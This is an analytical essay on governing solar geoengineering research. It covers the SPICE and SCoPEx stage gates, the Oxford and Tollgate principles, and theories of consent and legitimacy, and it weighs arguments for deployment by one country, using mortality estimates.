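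The procedure responds to a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, nobody can foresee what it will become, and by the time people know, it is often too expensive or disruptive to change. Regular checks give outsiders a chance to object while stopping is still easy. This is especially important for aerosol injection because of the termination effect. But it also means the gates are most useful early on, when the experiments are harmless and reveal the least about the eventual risks.

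### SPICE and the balloon that never flew

The first geoengineering project to go through a stage gate was the British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), which studied how to get particles into the stratosphere. For one part of the project, the team planned to tether a balloon a kilometre above a deserted field and pump up about 150 litres of water to see how the balloon and its tether behaved in the wind. The water could not have affected the climate.

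The funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, required the team to satisfy a panel before the balloon could fly. In September 2011 British funders postponed the test on the panel's recommendation, so that the team could consult more widely. Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the panel, and Richard Owen reviewed the process in *Nature* two months later. They thought the framework should have existed before anyone conceived the project, and that the team should not have announced a date before satisfying the panel.

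Matt Watson, the lead scientist, broadly agreed in *Good governance for geoengineering* (2011), a post on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer, but he defended the announcement. He wrote that his team had tried to be as open as possible and that nobody had told them clearly enough that they would face a stage gate. Two of the demands conflict here, because researchers who publish their plans early, as the principles require, can look as though they are taking approval for granted.

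In May 2012 the team cancelled the flight. Watson explained why in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), a collection of scientists' comments. He said there were no agreed international rules, and he felt that testing even a harmless one-twentieth-scale model was premature, though many of his colleagues disagreed. He also said that resolving the issues would take time and that a late test would be of little use to the project.

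His other reason was a patent application on the delivery technology. Peter Davidson, an adviser at the workshop that led to SPICE, had filed it with Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, as Scientific American's *Canceled* reported. They had filed it before the project was proposed, but most of the team learned the details only a year into the work, after the partners had signed an agreement to publish all their results and not to profit from them. Hunt replied that engineers routinely patent their work, that he expected no revenue, and that any money would go to climate charities. Issues in Science and Technology's *Time for a Government Advisory Committee on Geoengineering Research* reports that the application raised suspicions that private profit might be driving the research.

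Rayner and colleagues write that the team cancelled the test "for different reasons" from those that had delayed it, and that the stage gate served its purpose well. The scientists' comments make that distinction less clear. Hunt said that the funder had taken a very long time and never given its approval, and that the team had "had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, pointed out that the project had never cleared the gate, which was reason enough to postpone. The patent and the lack of rules mattered, but so did a review that lasted until the experiment was no longer worth doing.

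The damage to the science was small. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, called the balloon an "optional extra", and the rest of SPICE continued, with kites in place of the balloon. The method had mixed results. The panel had the power to stop an experiment and used it to make room for public discussion, but a gate with no deadline can amount to a ban that nobody has decided on.

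### SCoPEx and its advisory committee

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a more direct test because it involved real particles. David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to release aerosols in the stratosphere and measure how they behaved in the plume. According to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), it would have been the first outdoor experiment in stratospheric aerosol injection. Jinnah, Talati and their colleagues all sat on the independent advisory committee that Harvard set up in 2019 to write a governance framework for SCoPEx. The idea for the experiment was about five years old by then, so work on the rules again started after the project did.

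The committee devised a five-part review covering engineering safety, finances, legal issues, scientific merit and engagement with society. Scientific American reported that it spent much of its time on engagement. It recommended that researchers start engaging early, involve social scientists, avoid assuming they know what a local community is worried about, and plan how they will respond. The Oxford Principles don't require that last step, so a team could consult people thoroughly, ignore them and still comply.

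In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a test flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden. Keutsch's team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work. On 18 March 2024 he announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment, and the committee published its final report. Shaw and Stock, in *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's official statement, praise the report as a model for future projects but do not say why this one ended. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, says the field tests never took place because environmentalists and Indigenous residents opposed them. The HOME! Alliance (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, claimed the cancellation as a victory after years of international pressure.

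Talati (2024), in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, noticed that both sides took SCoPEx as proof of what they already believed. People who want less regulation concluded that governance slows research down, and opponents of the research concluded that nobody can govern it well. Neither conclusion follows from one project, especially one whose committee was still writing the framework while the experiment was supposed to be under way. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues argue for standard or central rules set in advance, which would at least keep researchers and residents from having to argue about the procedure and the experiment at the same time.

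In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), another member of the committee worried that the public disputes in Sweden and in Alameda, California, where scientists had tried to test marine cloud brightening, would make researchers less open. One researcher had already said so. The comparison with Make Sunsets gives this fear some support. SPICE and SCoPEx announced their plans, accepted outside review and never flew, while Make Sunsets simply launched its balloons. If careful projects stop and careless ones go ahead, voluntary principles could favor careless researchers.

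### Later codes and what has become binding

*Can Formal SRM Governance Be Built From Informal Principles?* by Manon Simon, Kerryn Brent and Jan McDonald (SRM360, 2025) compares ten sets of principles published between 2009 and 2022, starting with Oxford's. Later proposals mostly build on earlier ones, and most of their authors work in wealthy countries. The table shows how many sets include each provision.

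| Provision | Sets that include it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Transparency and access to information | 10 |
| Public participation processes | 10 |
| Preventing negative commercial influence | 9 |
| Ways of responding to damage | 9 |
| Stage gates | 8 |
| Participation in approving a project | 6 |
| Engagement with Indigenous groups | 5 |
| A moratorium | 4 |

All ten proposals call for researchers to involve the public, but only six would give the public a part in approving a project. None specifies whom researchers must consult, when, or about which activities. Simon and her co-authors also warn that stage gates become moratoria in practice unless the criteria for passing them are clear, which fits what happened to SPICE.

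The Oxford Principles are aimed mainly at researchers, while the Calgary Code, a code of conduct that Anna-Maria Hubert published in 2017, also addresses governments and international policymakers. The Tollgate Principles of 2018 endorse the Oxford Principles only in part, and some critics find them too procedural.

The American Geophysical Union, a large association of earth and space scientists, published an ethical framework for climate intervention research in October 2024. According to a contributor's account in Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024), it calls for participation, transparency and independent review. Under the framework, funders should require an independent body to approve research with significant risks, including possible cross-border effects, before it begins, with closer scrutiny as the scale or risk grows.

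The American framework differs most from the Oxford memorandum on whether geoengineering research would undermine efforts to cut emissions. In 2009 Rayner and his co-authors noted that there was no empirical evidence that it would. The framework treats this as a central danger, which can arise from computer models and laboratory work as well as outdoor tests. The mixed results of the laboratory game by Cherry and colleagues support a position in between.

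As of 2025, Simon and her co-authors knew of no law or institutional process written specifically for solar geoengineering research, apart from arrangements for individual projects. All ten sets of principles are voluntary, though some older general duties in international law overlap with them. The bans in Tennessee and Florida are binding, but they forbid releases altogether instead of setting out how to decide about them.

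The principles have had the most force when funders made them conditions of a grant. Hunt explained that the SPICE team could not fly its balloon because its funder had told it not to spend the grant on the flight until the review was over. British funders still attach such conditions, though unevenly. When the contributor to the American framework wrote about them in October 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency was promising to have a committee oversee its outdoor experiments and to include ethicists and social scientists in its projects. The Natural Environment Research Council, which funds computer modelling, was relying mainly on ordinary university procedures, which the writer considered inadequate. These conditions bind only researchers who need the grant, and neither Stardust nor Make Sunsets has a public funder that could refuse to pay.

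## Consent and legitimacy in a decision that affects everyone

Funders can require researchers to publish their plans and hold public meetings, but they cannot give anyone the right to set the world's temperature. The Oxford Principles treat consent as an ideal and leave open where that right would come from. Philosophers have since tried to answer this question, and they disagree about whether consent is the right standard.

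### The Tollgate Principles

The main critique of the Oxford Principles comes from Gardiner and Fragnière (2018), in *The Tollgate Principles for the Governance of Geoengineering*. They admire the Oxford Principles but find them mostly procedural, with too little about justice, respect and legitimacy. They propose an alternative set, which they see as "the price that must be paid" for an ethically defensible policy.

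Suppose a public agency runs an aerosol programme, consults widely, publishes its data and lets an independent panel assess the results. The panel finds that hot countries gain more than drought-prone ones lose, and the agency carries on without paying compensation. It has arguably followed all five Oxford Principles, which leave the meaning of "the benefit of all" open. Anyone who thinks the farmers in the dry countries have suffered an injustice has to appeal to something outside the principles. (In fairness, Rayner and colleagues meant the principles to capture deeper social values, so the dispute is partly about how much to spell out.)

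Gardiner and Fragnière also think the phrase "public good" is seriously misleading. A sunshade fits the economists' definition, but so would a drought that reached everyone. People who hear officials call the sunshade a global public good may assume that it is good for everyone, which is the point in dispute.

The ten Tollgate Principles go beyond the Oxford Principles in several ways. The public whose interests count includes future generations and the natural world. The bodies that authorise research programmes, large trials or deployment must represent that public and meet standards of justice and legitimacy. Researchers must consider the interests and values of affected people as those people describe them. A technique belongs in policy only if some ethically defensible form of it would be feasible and reasonably predictable in time to help. Any policy that includes geoengineering must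 be better than the other available climate policies and protect basic interests such as human rights.

The last requirement adds a comparison with the alternatives, which the Oxford Principles lack, but much depends on the word "available". Aerosol injection probably fails the test if steep emission cuts are available, though it might pass if governments could make those cuts but won't.

The Oxford and Tollgate principles also treat participation differently. The Oxford principles borrow from the rule that people must consent before researchers experiment on them. The Tollgate principles focus mainly on whether the body in charge has political authority, which existing institutions may lack.

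Several philosophers published short replies to the Tollgate Principles in 2018, including David Morrow's *Putting the Tollgate Principles into Practice*. The principles are difficult to apply. A funding council can easily check whether a team has published its plans for a balloon flight, but it would struggle to check whether the flight respects the interests of people who will be alive in 2150. Another reply, *Examining the Implications of the Tollgate Principles for the Governance of Geoengineering*, points out that the requirements also matter beyond geoengineering. If a government needs authority from future generations before it cools the planet, it presumably needs the same authority before it licenses a coal mine, and no government has ever sought it. Defenders of the principles could accept this and conclude that energy policy fails to meet them too.

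Adam Briggle warned readers to "beware the Toll Keepers", who decide who gets through. A standard as broad as justice gives a lot of power to whoever interprets it. People disagree about what justice requires at least as much as they disagree about solar geoengineering, so somebody would need a procedure for choosing an interpretation. The substantive principles therefore can't replace the procedural ones.

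Gardiner and Obst (2026), in *Beware the Toll dodgers*, reply that the greater danger comes from people who would dismiss the Tollgate Principles and other ethics-centred approaches. They don't claim that the principles are final. Make Sunsets gives their warning some support, since it launched its balloons without first meeting any such ethical requirements. But SPICE showed that a review with no deadline can stop a harmless experiment, and more demanding principles would reduce only the first of these dangers.

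### Who counts as affected

The all-affected principle is the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *Consenting to Geoengineering* (Wong 2016) links it to a view many liberal philosophers share, that an institution has rightful authority over people only if it can justify itself and its decisions to them.

The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided. If Canada and the United Kingdom proposed to inject particles only over the Arctic, farmers in the Sahel should have a say if the plan would change their rainfall. But climate models might give conflicting results on that, and someone would then have to settle a scientific dispute before anyone knew who was entitled to vote.

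Most of this difficulty disappears with a planetary sunshade, since everyone on Earth would live in a slightly different climate. Wallimann-Helmer (2018), in *Caution in Defining the Public for Legitimate Geoengineering Governance*, criticises Gardiner and Fragnière for defining the public so broadly that their definition also covers techniques with local effects, such as painting roofs white. But he accepts that the public for stratospheric injection is global, and he gives a good reason for letting that public take part. Nobody can distribute the risks of geoengineering justly, for technical and other reasons, so the distribution must at least be legitimate, which requires the people at risk to have a fair chance to influence it. They would also have to help decide on compensation, because money alone can't make up for losses such as damage to cultural heritage.

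Being affected by a decision doesn't settle how much say someone should have in it. A rice farmer whose monsoon weakens has far more at stake than an office worker in Oslo who notices a paler sky. If each has one vote, the majority could outvote the people who stand to lose the most, as with the drought-prone country in Weitzman's model. Weighting votes by stakes would require someone to measure them, and every government would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

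The all-affected principle also covers people whom a refusal to deploy would affect, such as families on the coast of Bangladesh if a world assembly voted against cooling. They have the same kind of claim to take part in the decision as people who fear that cooling would cause drought, so the principle favours neither deployment nor inaction.

Most of the people affected may not have been born yet. A programme might last for more than a century, and at roughly current birth rates more than 10 billion people will be born in that time. Wallimann-Helmer argues that nobody can represent them democratically, because they can neither choose their representatives nor hold them to account. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, but current ministers make the appointment, and a Welsh person born in 2080 will have no way of objecting to it. The same problem applies to nature,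 whose representatives would also need particular moral beliefs to do the job, whereas voters in a democracy may elect someone with any values.

Future people can't take part in the decision as voters do, but this is no reason to ignore them, since the present generation could limit what it does to them. McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, assumes that people alive now must not recklessly endanger the basic interests of later generations, such as secure access to food, water and shelter. She worries that research could create so much momentum that deployment becomes hard to avoid. She therefore argues that any system for governing the research should be able to detect this and slow it or shut it down, and she would not exempt even computer modelling in advance.

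Others argue that research protects future people by giving them a tested technology to use in an emergency. McKinnon answers that a tested technology could be more dangerous than an untested one in the hands of a ruthless regime, since it would be more likely to work. That is true of almost any useful technology, and the danger has to be weighed against the good that decent governments might do with it. Her shutdown requirement seems sound either way, because it would protect future people without pretending that they had consented.

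### Why a say is not a veto

Some critics think that aerosol injection could never be democratic, because people could not opt out of it or directly decide its course once it had begun. Wong attributes this argument to Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the SPICE panel, and Bronislaw Szerszynski.

*Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018) rejects the argument that solar geoengineering is incompatible with democracy. It holds that a technology has no built-in politics and that democracy doesn't have to mean deliberation by everyone. *Can solar geoengineering be democratically governed?*, from the geoengineering governance initiative C2G2, adds that a political process meant to make binding decisions cannot include a right to opt out. Someone who votes against putting fluoride in the water supply has to drink the same water as everyone else, and few people think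 this makes the vote undemocratic.

The all-affected principle supports giving everyone a say in the decision, but not a veto. A person has a say if their vote or argument counts towards the result, even if they lose. A veto would mean that nothing happens unless they agree.

The comparison with water fluoridation is a good reply to the claim that solar geoengineering must be undemocratic, but it doesn't show that anyone could run it democratically today. Someone who loses a local vote on fluoride can campaign to reverse it, stand for the council, go to court or move to another town, whereas someone who objected to solar geoengineering would have no election to contest and nowhere unaffected to move. The losing side has a duty to accept the result only if there was a fair process in which it could have won, and no such process exists for setting the world's temperature.

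### Four kinds of consent

The simplest kind of consent is explicit, as when a patient reads the risks of an operation and signs a form. The signature counts only if the patient understood them and was free to refuse. Wong doubts that either condition could hold for solar geoengineering, because even scientists are deeply uncertain about the effects, and people may have no way to opt out.

If a programme needed explicit consent from everyone, a single refusal would stop it. If each of 8 billion people independently had a one in a million chance of refusing, about 8,000 refusals would be expected. For an even chance of no refusals, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. This calculation leaves aside young children, who can't consent, and everyone not yet born. McKinnon lists the consent of everyone affected by large experiments among the rules that could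 bring research almost to a halt.

More fundamentally, a unanimity rule also fails because it can forbid every option. People didn't unanimously consent to the warming either. If every course that affects the whole world needs everyone's consent, then both cooling the planet and leaving it to warm are forbidden, yet the world has to do one or the other. The rule gives an answer only if somebody first decides which of the two is the default and needs no consent, and whoever does so has made most of the decision.

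People can also consent through representatives, which is how most countries make treaties. Nearly 200 governments could agree to a programme on behalf of their citizens, and diplomats know how to organise that. But a government that no one elected can't easily claim to consent for its people, and an elected one might accept less rain in a dry province in exchange for cooler cities elsewhere. Requiring every government to agree would also give each state a veto, which would usually block good policies along with bad ones.

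Wong discusses two weaker kinds of consent. One is implied consent, which is inferred from what people accept elsewhere. For example, people who live with nuclear power stations have perhaps accepted any technology that is no riskier. This inference needs an objective comparison of the risks, but nobody knows the probabilities for solar geoengineering well enough to make one. People may also accept a danger in one part of their lives and reject it in another. The experts who make the comparison would also, in effect, be consenting on behalf of everyone else.

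Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they were fully rational and had no special interests to protect. It is the easiest kind of consent to obtain, since nobody has to be asked. Wong repeats an objection made by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and others that it is unclear why an agreement nobody made should bind anybody. If it binds people because the conditions were fair, then the fairness is what binds them and the consent adds nothing. Wong also doubts that one set of conditions could be acceptable to people with very different ideas of a good life.

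Hypothetical consent still has some value. Doctors rely on it when a patient arrives unconscious, because they can't ask, but they may not rely on it when a patient is awake and refuses. Most people now alive are like the awake patient, in that governments could ask them, at least through votes or representatives. People born in 2100 are more like the unconscious patient, and hypothetical consent is the only kind available for them.

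Wong argues that the choice between these standards depends on a person's idea of how politics should work. Someone who believes in participatory democracy, where people decide things directly after discussion, will want explicit consent. Someone who believes in electing leaders and letting them decide may be satisfied if citizens would accept the institutions. So critics can't conclude that people could never consent to a sunshade just because they have no direct control over it. They would also have to defend participatory democracy as the right standard for a decision that affects the whole world, including people who don't believe in it.

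### Rival accounts of who could have authority

Morrow and the climate scientists Kopp and Oppenheimer had modelled their earlier rules for large experiments on medical research, but they later changed their minds about part of the comparison. In *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management* (2013), they explain that one person's decision to join an antidepressant trial doesn't expose anyone else to the drug, whereas nobody can take part in a large solar geoengineering experiment unless everyone does. They argue that legitimacy plays the same role in such collective decisions as consent does in individual ones. An institution is legitimate if it has the right to govern, whether or not people believe that it does.

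To test for that right, Morrow and his co-authors use a standard that the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed for global institutions. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must not persist in serious injustices, must keep to its stated mission and methods, and must do more good than any feasible alternative. It must also be open about its work and let outsiders challenge and punish its failures. Morrow and his co-authors are reluctant to disregard the consent of large undemocratic states such as China, because so many people live in them.

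Morrow and colleagues argue that a group of benevolent experts would lack legitimacy if the public had no effective way to monitor or sanction it, even if the UN General Assembly had voted unanimously to give it control. They compare such a group to a benevolent dictatorship, which they consider illegitimate even if the public approved it at first, because the dictator could easily abuse the power.

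Their standard is meant for experiments big enough to change the climate measurably, and they don't claim it would be enough for deployment. Deployment would have more serious and longer-lasting consequences, so it might need stricter conditions, such as a larger role for the General Assembly. This limit is sensible but hard to keep to, because the largest experiments would themselves be a kind of deployment.

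*How to legitimately govern geoengineering* (Callies 2019) also builds on Buchanan's work but gives the public a larger role. Callies emphasises transparency, a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, and fair procedures. He divides fair procedures into fair terms of inclusion, which determine who takes part, and fair terms of participation, which determine how much influence each participant has. A conference that invited small island states to speak for three minutes each and then let the G7 decide would meet the terms of inclusion but probably not those of participation.

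Callies leaves the final criteria to the international community, which would then need a fair way to deliberate about what counts as fair. Any account of legitimacy faces this problem, and countries have usually dealt with it by starting from a flawed process and improving it. *Governing SRM research for legitimacy and justice* takes this approach. It recommends changing the structures and procedures of the bodies that already oversee research, and pays particular attention to groups whose views officials tend to overlook or misdescribe. For example, a panel might ask reindeer herders in northern Sweden whether a balloon would disturb their animals, when the herders actually object to the idea of cooling the planet.

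Patrick Taylor Smith's *Who May Geoengineer* (2021) starts from power instead of institutions. It holds that one party dominates another when it has superior power over the other and can use that power arbitrarily. Power is arbitrary, in Smith's sense, when the people under it can't contest it or hold anyone to account, and no shared public rules constrain it. A dictator who always distributes wealth justly still dominates her subjects, because it is up to her whether to go on doing so. An elected government may have just as much power without dominating anyone, if courts, elections and a constitution keep it in check.

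A country that controlled the world's temperature alone would arguably dominate everyone else even if it chose the temperature well, because the rest of the world would have to hope that it went on choosing well. In *Who May Geoengineer II*, Smith describes the ideal as a global regime with both fair procedures and just results, but he thinks such a regime is unlikely to develop.

The accounts differ most over why the benevolent dictator is a problem. Morrow and colleagues object to the risk of abuse, so much of their objection would disappear if the other countries could be certain that a deployer would never abuse its position. Smith considers the dependence itself a wrong, which certainty about the deployer's good behaviour wouldn't remove. Under old marriage laws, a husband could control his wife's earnings, and he might spend them exactly as she wished for forty years. Many people think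 she still had a complaint, because the money was hers and he had the final word. Anyone who shares that view has a reason to accept Smith's account as well.

### Two complaints against a lone deployer

People who object to unilateral deployment often conflate two complaints, that it would harm them and that the deployer had no right to decide, but either can be valid without the other.

Suppose the United States starts cooling the planet in 2045 over the objections of Brazil, whose scientists fear it will reduce the country's rainfall. The rains continue, heatwaves ease, and by 2055 Brazilian harvests are larger than they would have been without the programme. Brazil can't reasonably complain that the programme harmed it.

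Even with good harvests, Brazil can still complain that nobody gave the United States the right to decide. For ten years, officials in Washington have chosen the temperature in Brasília, and Brazilians have had no way to vote them out or overrule them. If a new president wants more cooling, or Congress cuts the budget, Brazil will have to live with that too.

Suppose Brazil had joined a treaty after a free debate at home and had a real share in the decisions, and the programme then caused a drought. Brazil would have been harmed and might be owed compensation, but it could hardly say that the others had no right to act. A complaint about harm and a complaint about the right to act can therefore each be justified without the other.

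The two complaints also need different remedies. Money could make up for at least some of the damage from a drought, but Brazil would be just as dependent if Washington sent it a cheque every year and kept control of the aircraft. To answer the second complaint, the United States would have to share control, for instance by giving other countries votes on the level of cooling and agreeing to be bound by the result. It could still do this after an unauthorised start, though that would not undo the wrong of the first ten years.

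The second complaint might be serious and still matter less than the lives that the cooling saved. It also applies to greenhouse gas emissions. A few large economies have done much to warm Dhaka over decades, and Bangladeshis had no vote on that either. This is why Smith thinks that vulnerable countries with low emissions may have a special permission to deploy aerosols.

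## Whether the harm of inaction justifies acting without agreement

The permission that Smith has in mind covers only countries that did little to cause the warming. But the harm of inaction might seem to justify much more. If people will suffer whether or not anyone cools the planet, any country could argue that it doesn't need agreement:

1. Continued warming harms people who did not consent to it.
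2. Deployment would also affect people who did not consent to it.
3. If no option has everyone's consent, the lack of consent counts against none of them.
4. So an actor who judges that deployment would do less harm may go ahead alone.

Luke Iseman came close to this when he defended Make Sunsets by saying nobody had asked him about runaway climate change. Academic supporters of solar geoengineering rarely go as far as step 4, but their work on the harms of inaction makes the earlier steps much stronger.

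### What cooling might do for the poor

In 2016 Joshua Horton and David Keith argued that research into solar geoengineering is justified because the knowledge could benefit everyone, and the global poor most of all. Horton's *One Good Reason Why the Left Should Give Geoengineering a Second Look* gives some of the reasons the poor could benefit most. High temperatures damage crops while they germinate, and warming over three decades has already reduced yields. Poor people depend more directly on local ecosystems, and poor coastal communities can't easily move. Many of these harms are likely to be worst in the tropics, where most developing countries are.

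Svoboda (2019), in *The potential for climate engineering with stratospheric sulfate aerosol*, agrees that the case for more research is strong, especially on how aerosols might reduce injustices caused by emissions, but warns that the models are uncertain and that injection could create new injustices. None of this justifies deployment, let alone deployment by one country. Justifying deployment would require showing that its benefits are larger than its harms, which requires quantifying both.

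### The estimate of deaths averted

Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, made a first attempt to estimate how solar geoengineering would affect temperature-related deaths. They considered the world of 2080, about 2.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. In their main climate model, they doubled the carbon dioxide in the air and then dimmed the sun by 1.7%, which cooled the planet by 2.2 °C. They estimated how the change in daily temperatures would affect death rates in each of 24,378 regions, using an earlier study of 40 countries that allowed for income and for how far people had adapted to their climate.

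A study led by a Georgia Tech researcher estimated that 1 °C of cooling would prevent about 4 deaths a year per 100,000 people. For the 11.7 billion people it assumed would be alive in 2080, that is over 400,000 deaths a year, or more than 4 million for every decade of delay. But the study's 90% interval runs from 1.2 million more deaths a year to 2.7 million fewer. Georgia Tech announced in a press release that cooling could save "as many as" 400,000 lives a year, which makes the central estimate sound like the maximum.

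Sulphate particles would also kill some people directly, through air pollution and extra ultraviolet light. Harding and colleagues used an existing estimate of 26,000 such deaths a year for 1 °C of cooling. On the central estimates, the cooling would save about 13 times as many people as the particles killed. But after allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, Harding and colleagues found only a 61% chance that the programme would save more people than it killed, even before counting droughts. Almost all of the uncertainty is about how temperature affects deaths, so better knowledge of the particles would barely reduce it.

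The result also depends heavily on the model, so citing a single estimate can be misleading. In a second model, which simulated injecting particles at four latitudes to control several temperatures at once, 1 °C of cooling had almost no effect on temperature-related deaths in the 2050s. After adding the direct harms, Harding and colleagues found a net increase of 2 deaths per 100,000 in the 2040s and a net reduction of 8 by the end of the century. An earlier draft by Keith and Harding estimated the benefit at about a hundred times the direct harm, by comparing outcomes with and without cooling at the end of the century under very high emissions.

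The gains and losses also go to different people. Cooling reduces the death rate for 65% of the world's population and raises it for the other 35%, mostly in colder and richer places, where more people die of cold. In the main model, each degree of cooling prevents 4 deaths per 100,000 in Delhi and causes 14 per 100,000 in Boston. Most of the people affected either way are over 65.

The estimate by Harding and colleagues supports the claim that inaction harms people, particularly poor people in hot countries. But they modelled an idealised programme and assumed that any politically stable deployment would balance the two hemispheres, whereas a country acting alone might inject aerosols wherever it had bases. The estimate therefore fits a cooperative programme better than the unilateral one the argument is meant to justify. It also leaves out war, sudden termination and changes in rainfall,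 and Harding and colleagues warn that a favourable ratio of benefits to harms isn't enough to justify deployment.

### Self-defence by a threatened country

A country facing destruction might have a better argument for acting alone than one based on statistics. Smith imagines Oceania, a moderately wealthy island nation that rising seas are about to submerge. Sea walls would cost too much, and international negotiations are too slow. So Oceania develops and releases a reflective particle, and the island survives. If a neighbouring state had flooded Oceania by releasing a river, few people would deny Oceania's right to fight back.

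Smith nevertheless rejects the comparison with self-defence. People have no right of self-defence against a justified act, such as a lawful arrest. Some of the emissions that threaten Oceania come from people escaping dire poverty, and those emissions are arguably justified. Oceania also can't aim its particles at the aggressor, as an army can aim its weapons. Smith expects the worst disruption of rainfall in Africa and Asia, where most of the justified emissions come from, so Oceania's defence would mainly harm people who had done the least to it.

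Oceania might plead necessity instead, like a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. The hiker's plea works because a life matters more than a broken door. Oceania's case has lives on both sides, because cooling would also kill some people. Oceania could reply that cooling would save far more people than it killed, and the estimates by Harding and colleagues might support this. But most of the people saved would live elsewhere, so Oceania would be claiming a right to sacrifice some foreigners to save others, which is much more than a right to survive.

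Smith also objects to the way the harm comes about. If a gangster is trying to kill someone, the victim may perhaps shoot back even at some risk to bystanders, but may not leave a note that tricks the gangster into attacking a neighbour. Smith thinks that aerosol injection resembles the note, because it moves the climate threat from one group to another. This seems only partly right, because the size of the regional droughts depends on where and how much a country injects. The harder Oceania worked to avoid those droughts, the more they would resemble accidental harm to bystanders.

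Milgrim (2026), in *Geoengineering as Defensive War*, defends a stronger version of the self-defence argument. He claims that climate change is an unjust war against the states it will destroy, or so close to one that the ethics of war should apply. Injection might be the only defence that works in time. But a country whose harvest failed because of the particles could claim self-defence too, and bomb the tankers. Milgrim sees these conflicting claims as a serious problem for just war theory, which was developed for wars between identifiable enemies, and he thinks the theory needs revising. Without a successful revision, the argument would seem to justify both the injection and the attack on the tankers.

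Smith proposes treating deployment by vulnerable countries as a kind of revolution. Revolutionaries violate the rights of innocent people to replace an unjust order that nobody can reform lawfully. Smith thinks deployment can be justified in this way, but only if the deploying countries aim openly and sincerely at fairer relations between high and low emitters, include the people they will harm in the decision, and accept some sacrifice themselves. For example, Oceania might settle for less cooling than it wants and spend more on sea walls, to spare other countries some of the drought.

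The revolution must also succeed. If it fails, the violations were wrong, even if success had been likely. This is a strange standard for a decision-maker, because Oceania could not know when it launched whether it was justified. The requirement to include the victims is more useful, since Oceania can know beforehand whether it has met it. Smith concludes that Oceania may not act unilaterally, so even an account this sympathetic to a desperate country's rights requires a coalition that includes the people downwind.

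He also thinks such a coalition would gain bargaining power over the rich countries, because it could threaten to stop injecting and let the termination effect hit everyone. That threat is hard to believe, because the coalition's own citizens would be among the least able to cope.

### Making emitters pay and overriding their refusal

Even people who think that Oceania acts wrongly may feel that others are to blame. In *The Liability of Greenhouse Gas Emitters for Harm Due to Solar Geoengineering*, Willners (2026) argues that emitters who did not deploy are also liable for the damage, because they helped create the circumstances that make deployment an understandable response. Most writers have assumed that whoever deploys should pay. Willners's Emitter Pays Principle is most attractive when deployment is a "venial" (pardonable) act of self-defence.

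Suppose a group of low-lying countries led by Bangladesh caused a drought in the Sahel. Under the usual rule, the farmers would have a claim against governments that could hardly pay. Under Willners's principle, they could also claim from the United States and Europe, and would be much more likely to be compensated. But a deployer that expects others to pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them, which would make the free-driver problem worse. Willners doesn't think the two rules exclude each other, and making the deployer pay part of the compensation would leave it some reason to be careful. The principle also doesn't establish that Bangladesh was entitled to act, since an act can be pardonable without being permitted.

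Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) go further in *Earned Consent*. They argue that consent isn't absolute, and that others may override it when the people withholding it are the main contributors to the emissions behind the crisis. The idea is appealing because if a man sets fire to his own garden, his neighbours don't need his permission to enter it and put the fire out.

This is harder to apply to countries. Milgrim points out that China, the United States and India together emit more carbon dioxide than the rest of the world combined, but that China and India do so because of their large populations. If total emissions decide the matter, India loses its right to refuse, although the average Indian emits little and faces dangerous heat. If emissions per person decide it, some small, rich countries lose theirs first. Citizens of the same country also differ in their responsibility. Harding and colleagues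 estimate that cooling would raise the death rate in Boston, mainly among old people, and a retired nurse there did not choose American energy policy.

Even if the American refusal can be disregarded, farmers in the Sahel have done nothing to lose their say. Overriding the emitters shrinks the group whose agreement matters, but that group still includes people other than the deployer.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* imagines a coalition of poor countries that threatens to start geoengineering if the rich world breaks its promises. The essay calls the coalition fanciful, but uses it to criticise the Oxford Principles for assuming that all of humanity shares a common fate. It interprets the principles as requiring the prior informed consent of all affected communities, which is stronger than their wording. The criticism is still partly right, because any rule that required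 everyone's consent would give the biggest polluters a veto. However, even the coalition in the essay would act only if a majority of its members approved.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think it takes more to justify doing harm than to justify allowing it. A surgeon with five dying patients may let them die for lack of organs, but may not kill a healthy visitor to save them. If this distinction matters, showing that inaction would cause more harm than action isn't enough to justify acting. Suppose a solar geoengineering programme killed 100 people through drought and saved 150 from heat. The deployer would have killed the 100, whereas without the programme it would only have failed to save the 150.

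People who judge actions only by their consequences reject the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. For those who accept it, whether inaction only allows harm depends on who is deciding. The United States has emitted a large share of the carbon dioxide in the air, so it helped cause the warming. A driver who knocks down a cyclist and drives off has done more than allow the cyclist to bleed, and in the same way a large emitter that does nothing is partly continuing to do harm. Bangladesh did almost nothing to cause the warming, so if it refrains from cooling the planet it is only allowing harm, most of it to its own people.

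The distinction therefore weighs most heavily against deployment by the countries with the best excuse for it. The large emitters can't use it to defend inaction, but they have trouble justifying deployment because they could instead protect the victims by cutting emissions and paying for adaptation. In an earlier essay, Smith imagines an emitter offering to remove the threat it has created through a strategy that is "risky for you but more convenient for me".

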